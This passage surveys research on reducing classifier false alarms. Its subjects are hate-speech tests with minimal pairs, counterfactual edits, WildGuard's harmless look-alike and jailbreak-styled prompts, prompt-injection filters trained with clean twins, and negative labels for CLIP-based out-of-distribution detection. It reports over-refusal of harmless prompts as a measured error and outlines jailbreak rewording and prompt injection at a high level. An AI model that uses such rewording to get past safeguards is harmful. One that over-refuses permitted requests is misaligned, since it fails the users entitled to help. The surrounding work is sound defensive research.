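*HateCheck* (2020) measures this weakness separately for each kind of sentence. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, several of whom complained that filters flag people who quote hate to condemn it. They then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short cases in total. Eighteen tests contain hateful cases, and the other 11 contain harmless cases that differ as little as possible from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

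Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial filters, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Cases | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases: missed | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |
| All harmless cases: flagged | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 13.4% |
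| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Positive statements that name a group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Swearing without hate | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

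Perspective missed the least hate but flagged almost every negated sentence. SiftNinja had few false alarms because it flagged little text overall. It still flagged most reclaimed slurs, which suggests that it relied on a list of words.

All four systems handled swearing well. The BERT models probably did so because their negative examples included many crude but non-hateful posts. Both collections of tweets had a separate label for posts that were offensive or abusive but not hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted those posts as non-hateful in training. The models probably had few examples of negated or quoted hate. The two BERT models shared the same design, so the gap between 79.4% and 41.3% on neutral statements is likely due to their training data.

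These rates do not predict how often a filter would be wrong on a real platform, because the cases average only nine words and were written to be difficult. The commercial systems may also have changed since the tests in December 2020 and January 2021. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

### Edits that flip the label

HateCheck uses minimal pairs for testing, but developers can also train on them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

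The method stops irrelevant words from predicting the label. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror", and 80 of them are negative. If workers rewrite every review to reverse its sentiment but keep that word, the edited versions add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews. The word now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts sentiment.

The next table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with ones trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited versions. The support vector machine is a simple classifier that uses word counts.

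| Classifier and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Support vector machine, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT, originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

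The edits lowered both classifiers' accuracy on ordinary film reviews by less than two percentage points and raised it on all three outside datasets. Across five types of classifier, accuracy rose in 14 of 15 such comparisons. Adding more original reviews did not have the same effect. BERT trained on 19,000 of them reached only 88.3% accuracy on edited reviews.

Each edit took a worker about five minutes and cost $0.65. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) automatically generated looser rewrites instead of minimal edits, and in some settings these worked better than edits made by hand.

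### Hate speech written to fool the filter

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) combined such edits with a form of hard-negative mining in which people wrote the examples. In each of four rounds, trained annotators wrote posts that they hoped the current model would misclassify, and the researchers retrained the model on the results. They collected about 41,000 posts in total. From the second round on, half of the posts were edits that flipped the label, for example by changing the target from black people to the local council.

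The model trained after the first round, before there were any edits, missed 9% of HateCheck's hateful cases and flagged 33% of its harmless ones. The model trained on the first three rounds missed 5% and flagged 7%. The edits may not explain all of the improvement, because 65% of first-round posts were hateful, compared with about half in later rounds, and the share of negatives affects how readily a classifier flags anything.

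HateCheck was also an unusually favourable test for this model, because Vidgen and colleagues had given second-round annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests similar ones. On fourth-round posts, which the model had not trained on, its average F1 over the two classes was only 76%.

### When the edit changes the wrong word

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) compared BERT models trained with and without edited examples and reported both false positives and false negatives. Their hate-speech data came from Vidgen and colleagues. For sexism, the edits only turned sexist posts into harmless ones, so every edited post was a negative example.

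| Task and test | False alarms without edits | False alarms with edits | Misses without edits | Misses with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: tweets that name a group | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech: HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism: tweets with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism: HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Training with edits reduced misses in all four rows but increased false alarms in three. False alarms did not increase for hate speech on HateCheck, where the overlap that Vidgen and colleagues warned about may have helped.

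Whether harmless look-alikes cause more false alarms depends on which word the editor changes. If "Women can't drive" becomes "Beginners can't drive", the only difference between the sexist post and the harmless one is the word "women", so the model learns to treat that word as a sign of sexism. It may then flag a woman's account of being harassed. An edit such as "It's a myth that women can't drive" keeps the word but changes the meaning. Sen and colleagues found that models trained only on edits to the group words tended to have the most false alarms. For hate speech, mixing these with other kinds of edit reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

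### Adding negatives to a deployed filter

Markov and colleagues began by defining in writing what their filter should not flag. For three of their five main categories (sexual content, hateful content and violence), they list similar but harmless content: medical and sex-education material, neutral statements about a group's identity, hate speech quoted for commentary, and neutral descriptions of violence. They give no such list for the other two categories, self-harm and harassment.

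They then looked for harmless text that the model got wrong, in three ways:

- **Selecting user data.** People labelled a mixture of random samples, samples with high harm scores and samples with scores near 0.5. About 60% turned out to be harmless, and those with high scores served as hard negatives.
- **Deleting words.** A program removed words from each training example for as long as the harm score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16 and exposed what the model relied on. About 97% of the remaining fragments were indeed unsafe, but some scores depended partly on punctuation.
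- **Testing by hand.** Staff found that the "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" did too, even in a sentence about cats.

An early version of Markov and colleagues' classifier confidently labelled "black women." as hateful. To correct this, they filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, to make a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but lowered it from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence. The synthetic set also contained harmful examples, so the negatives alone may not explain either change. The paper does not give separate rates for misses and false alarms.

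These templates have the same weakness as some of Sen and colleagues' edits, because the group's name decides the label. They teach the model that "selfish" alone does not make a sentence hateful, but not that "Latino" is harmless in an ordinary sentence. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from real users helped much more than the templates and raised the figure for hateful content to 0.843.

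### WildGuard's benign prompts

Chatbot filters have to classify requests as well as posts. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained such a filter on about 87,000 items and used GPT-4 to write two kinds of harmless look-alike. Some resemble harmful requests only on the surface, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Others discuss a sensitive topic safely. The first kind follows ten categories from XSTest, a test for excessive caution, including words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events.

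They also reworded harmful and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The reworded prompts are split almost evenly, with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless, so the style alone doesn't indicate the label. Among the synthetic direct requests, harmful ones outnumber harmless ones by 16,513 to 6,017.

Rao and colleagues removed one source of data at a time to see what each contributed, but they never removed the harmless look-alikes alone. When they removed all the synthetic direct requests, both harmful and harmless, F1 for detecting harmful prompts fell from 86.1% to 83.6% on public tests but rose from 88.9% to 89.8% on their own tests. These results do not separate misses from false alarms.

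They did report both errors when they placed different filters around the same chatbot and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in the style of jailbreaks.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
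| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

WildGuard blocked the most harmful prompts and refused the fewest harmless ones, but it had an advantage because its training data and the test prompts were produced with the same rewording method. Among the other filters, those that blocked more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones.

Newer filters trained on WildGuard's data raise few false alarms on XSTest, with rates of 4.80% in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) and 4.00% in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). Both papers call XSTest an out-of-domain test, which is only partly true because Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless prompts on XSTest's categories.

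### With and without look-alikes

Two 2026 studies of prompt injection filters isolate the effect of harmless look-alikes more clearly. Prompt injection is text planted in a document or message to give an AI system unauthorised instructions.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added two kinds of negative example to a classifier's training data. "Clean twins" match an attacked conversation but contain no attack, and look-alikes are harmless text that resembles an attack. In applications that appeared in training, the new classifier flagged 17% of twins and 11% of look-alikes, compared with 80% and 98% for a standard filter. The same classifier without the added negatives still flagged most of both, so the improvement came from the data. Misses did not increase, and the share of successful attacks that this classifier stopped rose from 91% to 95%.

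Each kind of negative example mainly reduced false alarms on examples of the same kind. Adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but with only look-alikes added, the classifier still flagged many twins.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar limit when it added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related language to the training data of two filters. The filters stopped raising false alarms on prompts written to a similar pattern, but still raised them on a set of 872 prompts from outside sources. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 did not change this result, so the filters probably needed more varied negatives.

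### Misses and false alarms in use

A filter's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs the test contains. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts. The suspicious words relate to prompt injection, so a filter trained to detect other harms may not respond to them. In *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters on different data, ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. The best-balanced filter for prompts in *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones.

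When harmful content is rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong, as with object detectors, even at a much lower false-alarm rate. Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of randomly sampled user data. In a million such samples, 1,700 would be hateful. A filter that caught 90% of them and flagged 1% of the rest would make 1,530 correct flags and 9,983 false ones, so only about 13% of its flags would be right.

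Image filters also trade false alarms against missed detections. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three filters on artistic nudes, all of which it counted as safe. The filter with the fewest false alarms on art flagged only 72.16% of the images in another collection, a rate the study presents as a drawback. All three filters flagged contemporary works that had been censored online more often than nudes from WikiArt, a collection of paintings and other art. A platform that bans all nudity would count many of these flags as correct, so its developers would have to put the same pictures in a different class.

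## 2023–2026: words as exclusion classes in vision-language models

Developers can describe an exclusion class to a vision-language model in words, much as they can list an out-of-scope label in a language model's prompt. They can therefore add one or thousands of these classes without collecting pictures of what the classes cover.

Most of this research uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector of length one. The match between an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. CLIP's developers trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet (Xu, Xu et al., *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, 2026). Training raised each image's similarity to its own text and lowered its similarity to the texts of other images.

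To build a classifier, a developer writes a text such as "a photo of a cat" for each known class. Developers commonly multiply each text's similarity to the image by 100 and use the results as the logits for softmax. The multiplication magnifies small differences. If an image's similarity is 0.28 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", the logits are 28 and 20, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.9997.

Maximum concept matching (MCM, 2022) applies the maximum softmax probability to CLIP, using its own scaling factor. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a teapot image that matches "cat" at 0.20 and "dog" at 0.12 gets the same score as a cat image that matches both words more strongly but with the same 0.08 gap.

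Adding the label "teapot" would fix this case, but Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClusterMine* that developers rarely know the outsiders' names in advance. Developers therefore need wording that works for outsiders nobody has listed.

### A second text encoder for "no"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* that ordinary CLIP cannot use negated labels such as "a photo without a cat". When they compared dog photographs with texts for "dog", "cat", "no dog" and "no cat", the four sets of matches overlapped.

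CLIPN therefore adds a second text encoder for negated texts. It starts as a copy of the ordinary one, and training changes only this copy and 16 adjustable vectors that replace words such as "without". The training data are captioned photographs. For an image and a caption, let s be the match with the caption and n the match with its negated version. The probability that the negated version is correct is

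q = exp(n/τ) / [exp(s/τ) + exp(n/τ)],

where τ is a scaling factor that the network learns. Training pushes q towards 0 for an image's own caption and towards 1 for the captions of other images. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, "no dog on a beach" is wrong and "no red car" is right.

The negatives are mismatched pairs, like the wrong lists of intents that Zaera and colleagues paired with requests. Some of these pairs will be mislabelled. If two of the 2,048 images in a batch show dogs on beaches, training treats each as lacking what the other's caption describes. A second part of the loss pushes each caption and its negated version in opposite directions, which raised AUROC by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on the four ImageNet tests.

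In use, CLIPN calculates q(i) for each known class and combines it with the ordinary probabilities p(i) to produce an exclusion output:

p(K+1) = 1 − [(1 − q(1)) × p(1) + … + (1 − q(K)) × p(K)].

It rejects the image if this is higher than every p(i). Suppose CLIP gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Image | q for cat, dog, horse | Exclusion output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
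| Cat | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.42 | Accept as cat |
| Teapot | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | Reject |

The rule needs no threshold, but it can reject a valid image that fits several classes. If CLIP divides its probability equally among three dog breeds and q is 0.4 for each, the exclusion output is 0.40, which is higher than each breed's 0.33, so the image is rejected. A simpler rule rejects an image if q for the most probable class is above 0.5. That rule would accept this image, but its score separated valid and outside images less well on ImageNet.

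With ImageNet's thousand classes as the known classes, CLIPN accepted 31.1% of images from outside those classes, compared with 42.7% for MCM. Both used thresholds that accepted 95% of images from the known classes. Part of this gap may come from the underlying model, because Wang and colleagues started from a CLIP trained on LAION-2B but took the MCM figure from the paper that introduced MCM.

They tested the threshold-free rule on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outside images. It accepted 45 outside images, while the maximum softmax probability accepted 171 even at a threshold of 0.9. This comparison doesn't count valid images that were wrongly rejected.

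*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) describes CLIPN's extra training as computationally intensive, but adds that the trained model works across a wide range of domains. Wang and colleagues, who developed CLIPN, were unsure whether it would work on specialised images such as medical or satellite ones.

### Thousands of negative labels

NegLabel needs no training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, who introduced it in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), took candidate words from WordNet, a large lexical database. They kept the 10,000 whose text vectors were furthest from those of the known labels. These negative labels then compete with the known ones:

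score = known total / (known total + negative total),

where each total is the sum of exp(100 × match) over the labels in that group. The score is the share of the softmax probability that goes to known labels. The rest is what an exclusion class would receive if it collected the probability of every negative label, as Roy and colleagues did with their 68 rare skin conditions.

Suppose an image matches two known labels at 0.28 and 0.20, and two negative labels at 0.26 and 0.25. Dividing every term by exp(28) keeps the numbers small without changing the score.

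| Label | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.28 | 1.000 |
| Other known class | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| Negative label | 0.26 | 0.135 |
| Negative label | 0.25 | 0.050 |

The score is 1.0003/1.185, or 0.84, so the image looks valid. If the negative labels also include a near-synonym of the correct class, such as "tabby" for a tabby cat, and that label matches at 0.29, it adds 2.718, more than all the other terms combined. The score then falls to 0.26, and the system would probably reject a correctly recognised cat.

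Choosing words far from the known labels should prevent this, but NegLabel measures distance with a percentile that in effect ignores the closest 5% of labels. With 1,000 known labels, a word can be close to as many as 50 of them and still count as distant.

Many weak matches can also add up. If an image has one good match at 0.28 and 10,000 negative labels each match at 0.20, the negative labels together count 3.35 times as much as the good match, and the image's score falls to 0.23. To reduce this effect, NegLabel divides its words into 100 random groups, calculates a score for each group and averages the results. With 100 such words per group, the score is 0.97. Grouping also limits the effect of a near-synonym. If it lowers one group's score to 0.26 and the other 99 remain at 0.84, the average stays close to 0.84. However, Adaloglou and colleagues saw no benefit from grouping in their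 own tests.

The extra comparisons usually add less than 1% to the network's running time, and they leave the classifier's choice among the known classes unchanged.

### Learned negative prompts

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) let training choose the negative wording. Their method, NegPrompt, uses a text whose ordinary words give way to adjustable vectors. For the class "cat", the negative text vector is

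T(v(1), …, v(m), "cat"),

where T is CLIP's existing text encoder and v(1) to v(m) are the adjustable vectors. Training changes these vectors and leaves the encoder alone, so NegPrompt avoids CLIPN's second encoder and its large collection of captions. The resulting texts need not correspond to any phrase a person could read.

NegPrompt learns only from images of the known classes. It can learn from these which images a negative text should not match, but it relies on CLIP's pretraining to determine which images from other classes the text should match.

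Xu and colleagues list ImageNet results for all these methods with the same size of CLIP model. Each figure is the share of outside images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of valid ones.

| Method | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| CLIPN | 23.9% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 31.1% |
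| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| NegPrompt | 6.3% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes almost entirely from the plant images. WordNet contains many plant names, and the negative labels that Xu and colleagues quote include *Amauropelta*, a genus of ferns, and the dwarf golden chinkapin, a shrub. An image of an unfamiliar plant can therefore match a botanical name among the negative labels.

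Results with a different word list support this explanation. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced NegLabel's word list with common English words. The share of plant images accepted rose from 1.9% to 65.4%, and the share of textures rose from 43.6% to 67.8%. Results for scenes changed by less than four points. NegLabel works best when its word list happens to name the outsiders or something like them, which makes those outsiders closer to known unknowns than to unknown unknowns.

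Adaloglou and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger CLIP model and six outside datasets, most chosen because they overlap little with ImageNet. NegLabel accepted only 2.5% of plants but 42.2% of outside images on average, worse than MCM's 35.2%. Negative labels can therefore worsen results when the model, the test images or the number of words changes.

### When a negative label fits a valid image

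Xu and colleagues looked for valid ImageNet photographs that NegLabel rejects. One, a picture of a triceratops, matched the negative label "Amauropelta" (a genus of ferns) better than it matched "triceratops". The two words have unrelated meanings, so they are far apart as texts. But CLIP's training compared texts only with images, not with each other, so the distance between two texts does not determine how well either one matches an image.

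Their method, InterNeg, therefore selects words by comparing them with images. For each known class, it averages the image vectors of 16 training photographs and measures how well the class's own name matches that average. A word can become a negative label only if it matches every class's average less well than that class's name does. If "cat" matches the average cat at 0.28, a near-synonym that matches at 0.29 fails. Of the words that pass, InterNeg keeps the 2,000 with the largest total shortfall:

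D = [b(1) − w(1)] + … + [b(K) − w(K)],

where b(i) is the match between class i's name and its average image, and w(i) is the word's match with the same average.

This selection lowered the share of outside images accepted only slightly, from 25.4% to 24.1%. Most of InterNeg's gain comes from images that the system receives in use. When an image scores below 0.35, InterNeg treats it as an outside image and searches for a made-up phrase whose text vector matches it. It adds the phrase to the negative labels if the phrase passes the same comparison with the known classes. The system accepted 14.0% of outside images with both the new word selection and these phrases, and 14.8% with the phrases and NegLabel's original words, so the new selection contributed less than one percentage point to the final result.

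AdaNeg, Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang's 2024 method, had already used incoming images to adjust the negatives. It stores images that it confidently sorts as valid or outside and builds new negative vectors from them. This lowered the average from 25.4% to 18.9%. Such methods can reinforce their own mistakes, because wrongly storing a valid image as an outsider makes the system more likely to reject similar valid images. InterNeg's comparison with known images is meant to filter out these mistakes. InterNeg did better than AdaNeg at every mixture Xu and colleagues tried, from 100 outsiders per valid image to one outsider per 1,000 valid images.

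Peng and colleagues assume that any large word list contains near-matches and try to subtract their effect. If a share τ of the list fits known classes, the average contribution of the true negatives is

(average over the whole list − τ × average over near-matches) / (1 − τ).

Peng and colleagues use τ = 0.5. At that value, if the list averages 3 and the near-matches average 4, the true negatives must average 2. Nobody has labelled the near-matches, so Peng and colleagues imitate them by adding slight random noise to the text vectors of the known labels. They also take 12,000 words from the densest parts of the list's text space, instead of selecting words by their distance from the known labels.

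Their method accepted 22.4% of outside images, three percentage points fewer than NegLabel. The subtraction may have contributed little to this gain, and the new choice of words may explain more of it. The noise typically changes a match by about 0.001, so the imitation near-matches are almost identical to the known labels. NegLabel's score depends on the ratio between the known labels' total and the average for the word list. Subtracting a fixed fraction of the known total leaves a score that depends on almost the same ratio, so images stay in nearly the same order within any one group of words.

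Adaloglou and colleagues change the known labels instead. Their method, ClusterMine, sorts unlabelled images of the known classes into 4,000 clusters and finds the WordNet entry that best matches each image. The most common entry in each cluster becomes a known label, and every other entry becomes a negative label. In the worked example, if "tabby" is the most common entry in a cluster, its contribution moves to the known total and the score rises from 0.26 to 0.95.

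This produces about 1,500 known labels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Adding more labels did not have the same effect by itself. When Adaloglou and colleagues added to ImageNet's class names the 500 WordNet entries closest to them as texts, the share of outside images accepted rose slightly, from 32.0% to 32.8%. Choosing labels based on the images mattered more than clustering, since a version without clusters accepted 26.4% of outside images, compared with 25.3% for ClusterMine.

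The next table compares each method with NegLabel. ClusterMine's figures come from the larger CLIP model and the six datasets, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Method | NegLabel | New method | What it uses besides the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | 25.4% | 18.9% | Known class names; images received in use |
| InterNeg | 25.4% | 14.0% | Known class names; 16 images per class; images received in use |
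| Peng and colleagues' method | 25.4% | 22.4% | Known class names |
| ClusterMine | 42.2% | 25.3% | Unlabelled images of the known classes |

ClusterMine's gain over NegLabel is partly due to NegLabel's weak setting. When Adaloglou and colleagues gave NegLabel 40,000 words instead of 10,000, it accepted 35.3%. They found that discarding words from the list generally made detection worse, which conflicts with NegLabel's practice of keeping only the most distant words.

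All these methods have trouble with near outsiders. On the OpenOOD benchmark's near datasets, with the smaller CLIP model, NegLabel accepted 69.5% of outside images, AdaNeg 67.5%, InterNeg 65.4% and ClusterMine 61.3%. But ClusterMine did much worse than AdaNeg on far outsiders, accepting 38.8% of them compared with AdaNeg's 17.3%. On textures alone, ClusterMine accepted 67.7%.

### Negative labels in object detection

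*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) applied negative labels to detectors that search a photograph for objects matching a text description. The labels name some of the objects that would otherwise count only as background.

GPT-4o, a language model, first suggests objects that look like the known classes but whose names have different meanings. NegAS discards suggestions that match CLIP's average image representation of the known objects too weakly, then keeps the 20 whose names are least similar to the known labels when compared as text. Using both criteria suits unknown objects that resemble the known classes better than using text distance alone, since the name of something that looks nothing like those classes would rarely be a close match for such an object.

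During training, a second branch gives more weight to background regions that match the negative labels. The detector learns to give all known classes low scores in those regions. Training changes only the adjustable vectors in the text prompts, and Zhang and colleagues remove the second branch afterwards.

These detectors use independent yes/no outputs, so there is no shared total of probability to divide. NegAS subtracts instead:

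score = highest known-label output − highest negative-label output.

An object that scores 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for its highest-scoring negative label gets a final score of 0.5. An object that scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for the negative label "teddy bear" gets −0.2, even though its "dog" score is almost as high.

The table shows the percentage of objects outside the known classes that YOLO-World, a detector of this kind, accepted at a threshold where it accepted 95% of known objects. The known classes were the 20 in PASCAL VOC or ten in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes.

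| Method | VOC: MS-COCO | VOC: OpenImages | Driving: MS-COCO | Driving: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 21.3% | 48.8% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Prompts tuned on known classes | 13.9% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 15.1% |
| NegAS | 9.9% | 23.3% | 20.9% | 3.6% |

Tuning the prompts on known classes alone made the detector worse at rejecting objects from unknown classes in driving scenes, so the improvement there comes from the negative labels. The negative labels also helped without the extra training branch. On VOC with tuned prompts, NegAS's subtraction accepted 11.4% of MS-COCO objects and 33.3% of OpenImages objects, compared with 13.3% and 42.7% for NegLabel's score.

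The gain on OpenImages depends heavily on the number of labels. NegAS accepted 40.6% of the outsiders with ten labels from the language model, 23.3% with 20 and 38.2% with 30. With words from WordNet-style mining, the figures were 45.0%, 42.4% and 40.8%. The language model's labels were therefore better by 19 points at 20 labels, the number used in the main results, but by less than five points at ten or 30. A developer cannot find such a favourable number without a sample of the real outsiders. Some conventional detectors did better than NegAS on this test, and the best accepted 11.3%.

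### What pretraining may already contain

These experiments treat an image as unknown if its category is missing from the developer's list of known classes, but CLIP may have been trained on many images of that category. Ferns, beaches and woven cloth are common on the internet, so CLIP's 400 million training images with text very probably include them, often with their names. A negative label such as "fern" works because CLIP has already learned what ferns look like.

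This is an advantage for a developer whose outsiders are ordinary things, but it is unclear how these methods handle something missing from the pretraining data, such as a new product or a newly discovered species. No negative label could name it, and CLIP might have no suitable features for it. None of the main experiments on CLIPN, NegLabel's successors or NegAS separates outsiders that were in the pretraining data from those that were not. Researchers could do so by removing some categories from the data before training a model, or by testing a model on things that appeared only after its data were collected.

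Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of the Places test images, which are meant to fall outside ImageNet's classes, overlap with those classes in meaning. A system may therefore be right to accept such an image, and a method that rejects more of them may only appear to be better.

Some differences are also hard to put into words. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tested medical vision-language models on microscope images, with outside images that differed in cell type or in how laboratories had produced them. With one of the models, MCM's AUROC was 47.3%, slightly worse than guessing, while a score based on distances between image features reached 80.5%. The benchmark has only one known class, with ten synonymous descriptions, so MCM's highest softmax probability indicates little more than which synonym fits best. *CLASP* did not test negative labels, but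 they could hardly help with a slide from an unfamiliar scanner, which shows the same kind of tissue and so has the same name.
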